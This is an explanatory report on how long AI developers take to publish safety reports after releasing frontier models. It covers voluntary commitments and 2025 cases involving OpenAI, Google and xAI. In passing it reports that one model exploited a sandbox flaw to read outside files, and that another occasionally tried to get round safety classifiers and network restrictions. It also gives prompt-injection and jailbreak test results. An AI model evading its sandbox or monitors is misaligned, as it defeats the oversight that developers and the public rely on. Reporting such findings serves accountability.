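# When Frontier AI Safety Reports Are Published Relative to Model Release

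## What is a safety report, and when does a model count as released?

A safety report is a public document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model, what risks it found and what protections it put in place. Developers write them mostly for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The question here is whether such a report should appear before the public gets the model, on the same day, or later. Companies tend to give people access in stages over weeks or months, so a single model can have several plausible release dates, which makes the report's timing harder to judge.

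Developers rarely use the term "safety report". OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, model cards, addenda and updates. A model card usually covers the model alone, while a system card also covers the safeguards and the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) borrows a common comparison of the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis and wheels. By that comparison, a model card describes the engine and a system card describes the car. Companies use the names loosely, so it is safer to go by a document's contents than its title.

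### What the report contains

Safety reports vary widely in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, counted 17 pages in a model card from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, including eight on frontier risks, two on other safety tests and half a page on external evaluations.

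Much of a long safety report covers ordinary capability tests, which measure how well the model writes software, solves mathematics problems or answers medical questions. These tests take up about forty pages of the Opus 5 card. Customers care about the results, but the results also matter for safety, because a model that is no better than its predecessor at anything is unlikely to be much more dangerous.

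Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding them through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. The developer compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, its standing policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when it finds them. Anthropic's framework has a threshold, CB-1, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and chose its protections accordingly.

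A score alone is of little use in this part of a report. If a model gets 60% on a virology test, for example, the reader still needs to know how human experts score and what result would have worried the developer. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute therefore looked for the test set-up, human or AI baselines and numerical thresholds, as well as the results.

Reports then describe the model's safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding separate programs, such as classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. A careful report distinguishes between the two kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) were run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, so those results measure only the safeguards inside the model. Reports also increasingly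 cover alignment, meaning whether the model does what its users and developer intend when it could do otherwise. Anthropic's Opus 5 card devotes about another forty pages to alignment.

Developers do most of this testing themselves but bring in outsiders for some of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes work by METR, an independent research group that tests AI models. It also records that an outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident even though it rated the severity as low. The company says that input from external evaluators contributes to its launch decisions.

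The last component of a safety report is an account of the decision to release the model. The "Release decision process" section of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 explains how the company gets from test results to a conclusion about deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework, under which senior leaders review an internal report on the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". The company may therefore have everything it needs to decide on a launch without having a report ready for the public.

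Safety reports are not only for technical readers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) list regulators, auditors, and hospitals, schools and public agencies that need to know what they are adopting. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have in mind companies that must judge the risk of building a model into their own products. Independent reviewers also use the reports. In *GPT 5.5*, a newsletter review of an OpenAI model, thezvi calls the card "where we start" whenever there is one. For other readers, Anthropic (2026) publishes plain-language summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub web page.

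### From the last checkpoint to general availability

Not every launch goes through all of the stages below, and some of them overlap. But the order is fairly stable.

**Final training checkpoint.** Training produces saved versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and the developer picks one as the release candidate. Testing starts well before this choice. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which is useful for measuring the model's full capabilities. The tests on the release candidate matter most because further training can change what a model does and make earlier results out of date. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the final rounds of safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 used the same version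 that the company released.

**Internal use** begins when employees start working with the model. This can itself be risky if the model is capable enough. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before internal use, then a period of restricted use before wider access inside the company. Internal use also produces evidence that benchmarks don't. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and included this finding in the card.

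Outside testers from government institutes, research groups and security firms get access to the model for a limited time and purpose, often while employees are already using it.

In a **limited preview**, a selected group of customers gets access. Google Cloud, Google's business-computing arm, describes an "early access" stage that is open by invitation only and may require a confidentiality agreement. Restricted access is the final stage for some models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

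**Public preview.** Anyone with an account can use the model, under a label which signals that the developer may still change or withdraw it. What the label implies depends on where one looks. Google Cloud says that previews are for test environments unless it states otherwise, and that the average preview lasts about six months. In its guide to the Gemini models, however, Google says that a preview model "may be used for production" and will typically have billing switched on, which in plain words means that businesses can run it in their live products and pay for it. (Google also has an "experimental" label, for models it considers less ready still.)

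**General availability** is the stage at which the developer declares the model finished and supported. Google Cloud uses the term for products that are open to all customers, ready for production use and backed by a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about how reliably the service will run.

Under this definition, general availability depends on reliability and support, not on when people outside the company can first use the model. Someone who wants to misuse a model has little reason to wait until it comes with a service-level agreement.

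A developer can draft much of the safety report early, including the account of the training data, the test methods and the results from earlier snapshots. The final results are available only after the release candidate has been tested. A developer that wants to publish on launch day therefore has to finish the report between choosing that candidate and opening access. During the same period, outside testers are sending in their findings and executives are deciding whether to launch.

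A developer can revise a safety report after publishing it. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected scores on a health benchmark after the company found that its tests were misconfigured, and another added an appendix on two more models.

### When the clock starts

A model's *public release* is the first day on which people outside the developer and its testers can use it, even under a "preview" or "experimental" label. The *disclosure lag* is the number of days from public release to publication of the first safety report for that model. Later corrections to the report do not change the lag. If a new model is covered only by an appendix to an older model's card, the lag runs to the date of the appendix.

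A developer can publish its safety report before, at or after release, and a rule can require any of the three. Publishing before release gives outsiders time to read the report before any of them can use the model. Anthropic's stated practice is to publish at release, with a system card "alongside each model release". If a developer publishes after release, people are already using the model before the report appears.

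An invented example shows how much depends on the starting date. Suppose a company trains a model called Heron.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Heron's developer selects the final checkpoint |
| 4 March | Employees start using it |
| 9 March | Outside testers get access |
| 16 March | Twenty invited companies test it under a confidentiality agreement |
| 20 March | Executives review the test results and approve the launch |
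| 24 March | Public preview opens to anyone with an account |
| 5 May | General availability; the company publishes its safety report |

The company can truthfully say that it published its report on the day Heron became generally available, which would make the lag zero. But the report came 42 days after the preview. The definition above gives a lag of 42 days, and I think any definition meant to track when the public is first exposed to the risk must do the same.

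The twenty invited companies are harder to classify. In the example they are testers, bound by an agreement and invited to find faults, so 16 March does not count as the release date. If they had used Heron for their own business, they would have been users, and 16 March would have been the date of public release even though most people still had to wait. Real previews often fall between the two, so anyone measuring lags needs to check what the participants could do with the model. The word "deploy" doesn't resolve the question either, because American state law defines it in its own way.

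Developers' own records can use the later date. Google Cloud's table of stable models lists the "release date" of gemini-2.5-pro as 17 June 2025, when the stable version came out. Measuring from general availability has a worse problem, because a model may never reach it. Google has shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and its guide lists no stable version of that model. *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, concerns the move to the replacement, another preview. A developer required to publish a report only at general availability would not have had to publish one for a model with that history, however many people had used it.

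### Late testing, late publication and no publication

People who complain that a safety report is missing may mean any of three different failures.

Late testing means the developer opens access before finishing the relevant tests, or after testing only an earlier version that differs in ways that matter. Nobody, including the developer, then knows the risks at launch. Late publication means the developer finished the tests in time but published the results after release. With Heron, for example, the executives had the results on 20 March, four days before the preview, and everyone else got them in May. With no publication, outsiders never get the results, whether or not the developer ran good tests.

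The disclosure lag measures only the timing of publication. Suppose Heron's developer had published a report on 24 March but had not finished its biological-weapons tests until mid-April. The lag would be zero even though the testing was late. Readers can detect this only if the report identifies the version tested and lists any unfinished tests. For example, Anthropic states that the results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. A launch without a report also doesn't establish that the developer skipped the tests, though it may have.

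Three weeks after a launch without a report, outsiders can hardly distinguish a developer that is still editing its report from one that never tested the model or never means to publish. Missing reports can also make the average lag misleading. A model without a report has no lag to measure, and if the average leaves it out, a company that publishes one report on time and withholds four will score better than a company that publishes all five a week late.

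## What had developers promised about the timing of their reports?

When arguments over missing safety reports broke out in early 2025, Google, OpenAI and several rivals had made three sets of public promises to disclose what their models could do. They made the first to the White House in July 2023, the second under a code of conduct that the G7 agreed that October, and the third at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of these promises included a date for publishing the report on a particular model. OpenAI's own statements since April 2025 come closer, because they tie publication to the model's release.

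### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth of the eight commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish. The commitment has no deadline and no enforcer. PBS pointed out at the time that the commitments calling for outside oversight didn't specify who would hold the companies accountable.

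The words "within scope" limit the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments were explicitly aimed at frontier models. "Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the time of each new launch. If it means July 2023, a company owes a report for any significant new model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, including the flagship models of 2025. If the frontier moves with each launch, a company owes a report only when its model is more powerful than everything else on the market, so a developer in second place could release one powerful model after another without owing a report. This second reading is hard to reconcile with a pledge about dangerous capabilities, and the list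 of named models also favours the fixed date, though not conclusively.

The second round of pledges that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the reporting clause but now compared each new model with the most advanced one that the same company had already produced. A company that trails its rivals therefore still has to report whenever it surpasses its own best model, while a company releasing a cheaper model less capable than its flagship does not, even if that model is more capable than anything a smaller rival sells.

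In both rounds, the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the text did not release them when a new president took office in January 2025.

### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 launched its Hiroshima process on AI at a summit in May 2023, and its leaders agreed on the resulting code on 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Press accounts sometimes conflate the two events. For example, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, place the Hiroshima meeting in October.

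Under the third action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which closely resembles the sixth White House commitment, developers should publish an informative "transparency report" each time they make a significant new release of an advanced system. These reports are unrelated to the "transparency reports" that California later required. The code is meant for the most advanced systems in general, so it can cover a model that equals its rivals without exceeding the current frontier. It also refers to "releases" where the White House text has "public releases", which if anything makes it broader.

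The G7 text is weaker in other respects. It is "voluntary guidance" and uses "should" where the White House commitments use "commit". It asks developers to keep their reports up to date but gives no date for the first version.

Companies also answer a G7 questionnaire about their general practices. The first answers were published on 22 April 2025, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers a calendar quarter and begins with how the company classifies risks. Because these answers describe a company, they can't replace the report that companies should publish with each significant release under the code.

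### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) dates the Seoul agreement to 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, and lists sixteen signatories. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Elon Musk's xAI, which was not one of the original seven companies at the White House.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in early 2025. This deadline does not apply to reports on individual models, and a company can publish a framework without disclosing anything about a model it will soon release.

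Paragraph VII contains the relevant promise for individual models. Companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the previous six paragraphs, which cover assessing risks, setting thresholds, reducing risks and assigning responsibility inside the company. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. The signatories separately affirm a list of existing best practices, including public reporting of capabilities and limitations. The reporting item repeats the heading of the sixth White House commitment but omits the sentence promising a report for every significant release.

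A company could therefore argue, though weakly, that it never promised in Seoul to write a separate report for each model. In paragraph I the companies agree to assess each frontier model's risks, including "before deploying that model or system", and it is difficult to be transparent about keeping that promise without publishing something about that model. But paragraph I gives a time only for the assessment, and paragraph VII gives none for publication. Belfield (2025) sets the two paragraphs side by side in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, a question the signatories had left open.

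The Seoul definition of frontier AI also closes the gap in the July 2023 text by including models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer in second place therefore can't easily fall outside the definition by being slightly behind.

### What the companies wrote for themselves

OpenAI updated its safety framework on 15 April 2025, after the first disputes had begun. The update replaced a beta version issued on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), so the April wording did not yet apply to the launches of February and March 2025.

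Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests, and the results go into a "Capabilities Report" for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. Covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, as well as some internal agents and some updates to older models. OpenAI also "will release information" about its results to the public "for major deployments", including the scope of the tests, the findings in each risk category and the reasons for deploying. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. The framework does not define "major" or set a date for the public release. As worded, it could require an internal report before a launch without requiring a public one at all.

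OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a web post published the same day to introduce the policy, is more definite. In it, OpenAI promises to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". "With" implies the same day or very near it, and "each" leaves less room for choosing among launches than "major" does. But the policy itself has the vaguer wording.

OpenAI has since addressed timing in a formal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework provides for details of OpenAI's assessments to appear in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". It applies to models that meet the legal definitions, some of which depend on the amount of computing used in training. The Preparedness Framework has no such cut-off. Binding law probably contributed to the firmer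 wording, although OpenAI had used similar words voluntarily about a year earlier.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the policy in use on 1 September, when OpenAI classified its Astra model at the framework's highest level of cyber capability.

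Other developers also have frameworks, many published around the Seoul deadline. The best known are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. They have influenced one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares a dozen such documents. The first shared elements it lists are thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), limits on deployment, and conditions for halting it.

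All four of these concern what a company does about a dangerous model, so a company could follow them fully and still publish its results a year late. Some frameworks, including OpenAI's, also have a clause on publication, but having a framework doesn't show that a company promised a report by a particular date. Companies can also make commitments outside their frameworks. Anthropic's stated practice of publishing at release is as definite about timing as anything OpenAI has written.

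### Does a report "for" a release have to come at release?

Many critics assumed that developers' promises covered the timing of their reports. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that some major labs had failed to make their safety reporting "keep pace with their actual model releases", and he judged that this fell short of the promises they had made to governments.

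The stated purpose of the reports best supports his view. The White House companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. The G7 wanted reports clear enough for people to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Someone who starts using a model in March gets no such help from a report that comes out in May. The required contents also support his view, since both texts call for the results of tests that determine whether a model is ready to leave development. A developer that ran those tests on time has the results by launch day, even if it has not finished writing them up. An unfinished report is less of an obstacle because the G7 asked for updates, so the developer can publish what it has and correct it later.

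The July 2023 document also states, in its rarely quoted introduction, that companies have a duty to ensure that their products are safe "before introducing them to the public". The next sentence explains that this means testing the systems, submitting them to outside testing, assessing their risks, and "making the results of those assessments public". Taken literally, this requires companies to publish the results before release, which is stricter than what most critics asked for. However, it is a statement of principle, and the sixth commitment, where a deadline would naturally go, doesn't repeat it.

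A developer defending a delay can reply that the drafters at Seoul could have set a deadline for public transparency, since they set deadlines for the frameworks and for risk assessment. On this view, the word "for" identifies the model a report must cover but doesn't set a publication date. Google's reply to questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this reading. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", thereby accepting that a report was due but not that it was late.

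Developers can also dispute whether a given launch counts. The word "significant" helps them most, because neither the White House nor the G7 text defines it. It might refer to the size of the launch or to the gain in capability, and a company could call almost any update insignificant on one measure or the other. "Public release" helps them less, because the commitments make no exception for previews, and a model that anyone can sign up to use is public in the ordinary sense, even if the company calls it an experimental trial. The comparison with the current frontier can support either side, depending on how one dates the frontier, though a company's marketing tends to weaken any claim that its model falls short. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and as the leader on common benchmarks, and Nolan and Kahn concluded that it was almost certainly in scope.

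A promise to inform users must at least mean informing them while they are still using the model. If the lack of a date permitted any delay, a company could wait three years to publish and nobody could show that it had broken its word. For any model in scope, a company therefore clearly breaches the White House pledge if it never publishes a report, or publishes one only after withdrawing the model. A delay of a few weeks defeats part of the pledge's purpose, but calling it a breach relies on inference, since the operative clause sets no deadline.

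OpenAI's promise to publish "with" each release should be easier to enforce, at least in public argument. But in the same sentence, the company lists deep research, its web-research agent, among the launches for which it had already done this. According to Nolan and Kahn, the system card for deep research came out weeks after the product. OpenAI had either forgotten the delay or considered a few weeks close enough to count as "with".

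## Which models were released in 2025 without a safety report, or with a late one?

Five models drew most of the complaints about missing reports in 2025: OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1. The other four eventually got safety reports, but people outside the companies had already been using them for three weeks to more than three months.

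### OpenAI's deep research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report with citations. The many test results in the launch post, *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025), are about capability, such as a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. According to the post, deep research ran on a version of o3, a stronger model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. At first it was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could make up to 100 queries a month.

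Critics noticed the missing system card immediately. In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller model, only two days earlier, but had released a product built on the full o3 with no card and no explanation. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who was sorry to see not "even any brief discussion of red teaming", the practice of having people attack a model to find its faults.

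Brundage also found the launch post vague about testing. OpenAI had written that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" over the following weeks and expected to open the product to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan in about a month if the product passed its safety checks. He asked whether the company had so far run only automated tests, and whether it would withdraw the product if later tests put the model in a higher risk category.

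The next day, OpenAI added a note to the post saying it had tested the early version of o3, rated it "Medium" risk and run further tests on the dangers of web browsing. It said it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users". OpenAI gave Mowshowitz the same statement, and it gave some information about its testing to Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, when the editor asked.

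Mowshowitz described the rule behind this statement as he understood it from OpenAI. The company had to finish its safety tests before any release, even a limited one. But it considered itself obliged to share the results only when it opened a new model to Plus or free users, rather than Pro users alone, or to developers through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software.

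He thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, because anyone could pay the $200 and open several accounts to get more queries, but he accepted that the product's slowness and query limits made serious harm unlikely. That is a reasonable defence of launching the product, but a weaker one of launching it without a safety report, because a high price keeps out casual users but not the determined, well-funded people whom dangerous-capability tests are meant to address. On 5 February, before it had published anything, OpenAI also extended access to Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

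On 25 February, OpenAI opened deep research to all Plus users and published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), as it had promised on 3 February. The disclosure lag, counted from the first release, was 23 days.

The card showed that this was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. In biology, several tests indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have meant a rating of High. OpenAI's safety framework at the time barred it from deploying a model that still rated High after safeguards. Pro users had therefore spent three weeks using a model whose underlying abilities were close to the High threshold, while outsiders knew only that it was rated "Medium".

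Some of the card would have been useful to subscribers who were uploading private files in early February. OpenAI had tested prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping the model will obey them. In the worst of the tests involving images, the attack worked 18.5% of the time on a version without the final safety training and 2.6% of the time on the released version. OpenAI warned that some real attacks would be more advanced than its tests.

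The main fault here was late publication, since OpenAI describes a final round of dangerous-capability tests before the launch. But some testing also took place after Pro users had the product. OpenAI says it "took the time before broadening the release" to do more human probing and automated testing of selected risks. The card describes red teaming by outsiders but doesn't date it, so Brundage's question remains partly unanswered.

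### Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash

The longest of the five delays, for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was the one critics discussed least. Google released an experimental version of this fast and relatively cheap model in December 2024 and put an updated version into the Gemini app for all users in late January. In *Gemini 2.0*, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced general availability on 5 February, and Google (2025) told developers in a post about the same launch that they could now build production applications with the model.

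Gemini 2.0 Flash still had no model card on 3 April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019, also according to the article. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists the model's card as "Updated 15 April 2025". The first version may have been published before that update, but at most twelve days before if TechCrunch was right.

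The card came out between three and four and a half months after the December version, or 57 to 69 days after general availability. One could argue for counting from the later date because the December version was a trial and Google changed the model before finishing it.

The Flash case shows that the problem extends beyond previews. By February, Google had declared the model finished and businesses could put it into their products, so Google couldn't use an experimental label to explain the delay. The label can also apply to part of a model, and the eventual card still classed Flash's image outputs as experimental. The case probably attracted less attention because Flash wasn't Google's strongest model and Google didn't claim that it led the field.

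### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google did make that claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model under an experimental label in late March 2025, probably on 25 March, since the model's technical name ends in "exp-03-25".

Within days, Transformer called Google's release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the announcement never used the word "safety". The newsletter mainly argued that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model. It also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Google's model was better than theirs, as Google's benchmarks suggested, it might be even closer. Higher benchmark scores are a good reason to ask about that risk, though they don't establish it. Google DeepMind had not replied by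 the time the newsletter was published.

Google then gave two explanations. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way. The next day, TechCrunch reported that Google considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release and planned to publish the model card once the model had moved past that stage. The explanations are compatible, but the first suggests a nearly finished report that should appear within days, while under the second Google could delay the card for as long as it kept the model experimental.

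A week later, Google still hadn't published a safety report. Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the government bodies that test advanced models, but Google didn't answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would accept a company putting a car or plane on the market and planning to look into its safety afterwards.

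The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, described a six-page document published three weeks after the model. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

Much of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is about performance, including a full page of benchmark scores against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The safety results fill one short table, and Google reports them only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often in response to written prompts. Without the older model's rate, a reader can't tell whether violations fell from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

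Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results for biological weapons, cyber attacks or any other dangerous capability, which were the results critics most wanted. It said a separate report on these was "coming soon" and promised a detailed technical report after the whole Gemini 2.5 series became generally available.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager". He thought the gaps might mean either that Google had released the model before it finished testing and still hadn't finished, or that it had adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users.

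The card counts against his first suggestion. Google states there that evaluations and red teaming took place before the release, and that an internal council reviewed the safety data and made the release decision, but it includes no results that anyone could check. His second suggestion is close to what Google openly told Kahn and Nolan, that it would publish the fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out later versions that Google had adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

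Google was making the model widely available to American college students around the time it published the card, while still calling it a preview.

#### Was the report weeks late or months late?

Google DeepMind published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after the model's public release. A longer report followed about three months after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) dates that report to late June, and Google DeepMind's index lists the model card's last update as 27 June. Some press accounts describe a delay of weeks and others a delay of months because they refer to different documents.

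According to Google Cloud's table, the stable version was released on 17 June, less than two weeks before the longer report. Nolan writes that the report came "months after the full version was released", which is right only if one counts from the experimental version in March.

The benchmark figures in Google's card come from the March version, so Google itself was treating that version as the one to evaluate. The card would have been 62 days early if counted from the release of the finished model.

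#### The British lawmakers' letter

The dispute continued after both documents were published. In late August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay a "failure to honour" the commitments Google DeepMind had made in Seoul and a breach of trust with governments and the public. They also objected to the card's lack of real detail on outside testing and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

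Nolan reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, and to commit to a set timetable for publishing safety evaluations of all future models. They also asked it to name, for each release, the government agencies and other outside parties that tested the model, and to give the exact dates of the testing.

The request about deployment matters most for timing because it would have ruled out the "experimental" explanation. If Google had accepted that definition in March, the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as a deployment, and Google's promises about deployed models would have applied from that day.

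Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This answered, nearly five months late, the question Google had left open in April. But Google didn't say whether the institute had tested the model before or after the March release, although the lawmakers had asked for dates, and it didn't name the other testers. It also gave no timetable and no definition of deployment.

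### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card came out. It offered the models only through its API and published no system card for them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) reports dozens of benchmark scores and gives examples from early customers, including Thomson Reuters, which tried the model on legal documents, and the investment firm Carlyle, which used it to extract financial data.

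OpenAI told reporters that GPT-4.1 would not get a safety report because it was "not a frontier model." According to Kahn and Nolan, the company's explanation was that its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan gave o3 and o4-mini as examples.

OpenAI's own figures partly support this. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 48.1% on a mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a reasoning model already on sale, scored 77.2% and 87.3%. But GPT-4.1 did better on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. It scored 54.6%, compared with 49.3% for o3-mini and 41.0% for o1, and OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding". The reasoning models in Kahn and Nolan's example came out on 16 April, so customers couldn't buy either of them for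 the first two days after GPT-4.1's release.

OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o "across the board". Its full safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which it would have held the model back, but Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The launch also pushed people towards GPT-4.1, because OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API three months later and described GPT-4.1 as similar or better on many key capabilities at a much lower cost.

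OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with what it had told Mowshowitz in February. By his account, releasing a new model through the API was one of the things that required the company to publish its safety work on that model, and GPT-4.1 was in the API from launch. Either the February rule had always applied only to frontier models, which his account doesn't mention, or OpenAI had narrowed it. On 15 April, OpenAI promised to publish findings with each *frontier* model release, which lets it decide which models are covered.

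In mid-May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave the mini version to everyone, including people on the free plan. It also launched a website called the Safety Evaluations Hub, with test scores for its various models. VentureBeat (2025) reported the figures for GPT-4.1:

| Test | GPT-4.1's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests | 0.99 |
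| The same, with harder requests | 0.86 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 |
| Resisting jailbreaks from StrongReject, an academic test set | 0.23 |
| Obeying the system's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them | 0.71 |

GPT-4.1 scored lower on StrongReject, one measure of safety, than both o3, which OpenAI considered more advanced, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model that GPT-4.1 was supposed to improve on. Customers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month before they could see this result. VentureBeat was less concerned and gave more weight to the human-written jailbreaks, which it considered closer to typical use.

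The scores that the hub published for GPT-4.1 about a month after its release are useful, but they don't amount to a safety report. They measure how often the model refuses requests and how easily people can talk it out of refusing. The figures that VentureBeat reports include nothing on biological weapons or hacking ability, and scores can't replace an account of how the company decided that the model was fit to release.

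### xAI's Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, through its API and to paying subscribers. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, written the next day, noted that the model "isn't even accompanied by a model card". The company wasn't calling it a trial, and it could hardly have said that Grok 4 was behind the frontier. xAI had presented results that put it ahead of other models on most of the major benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 73 on its combined index, against 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

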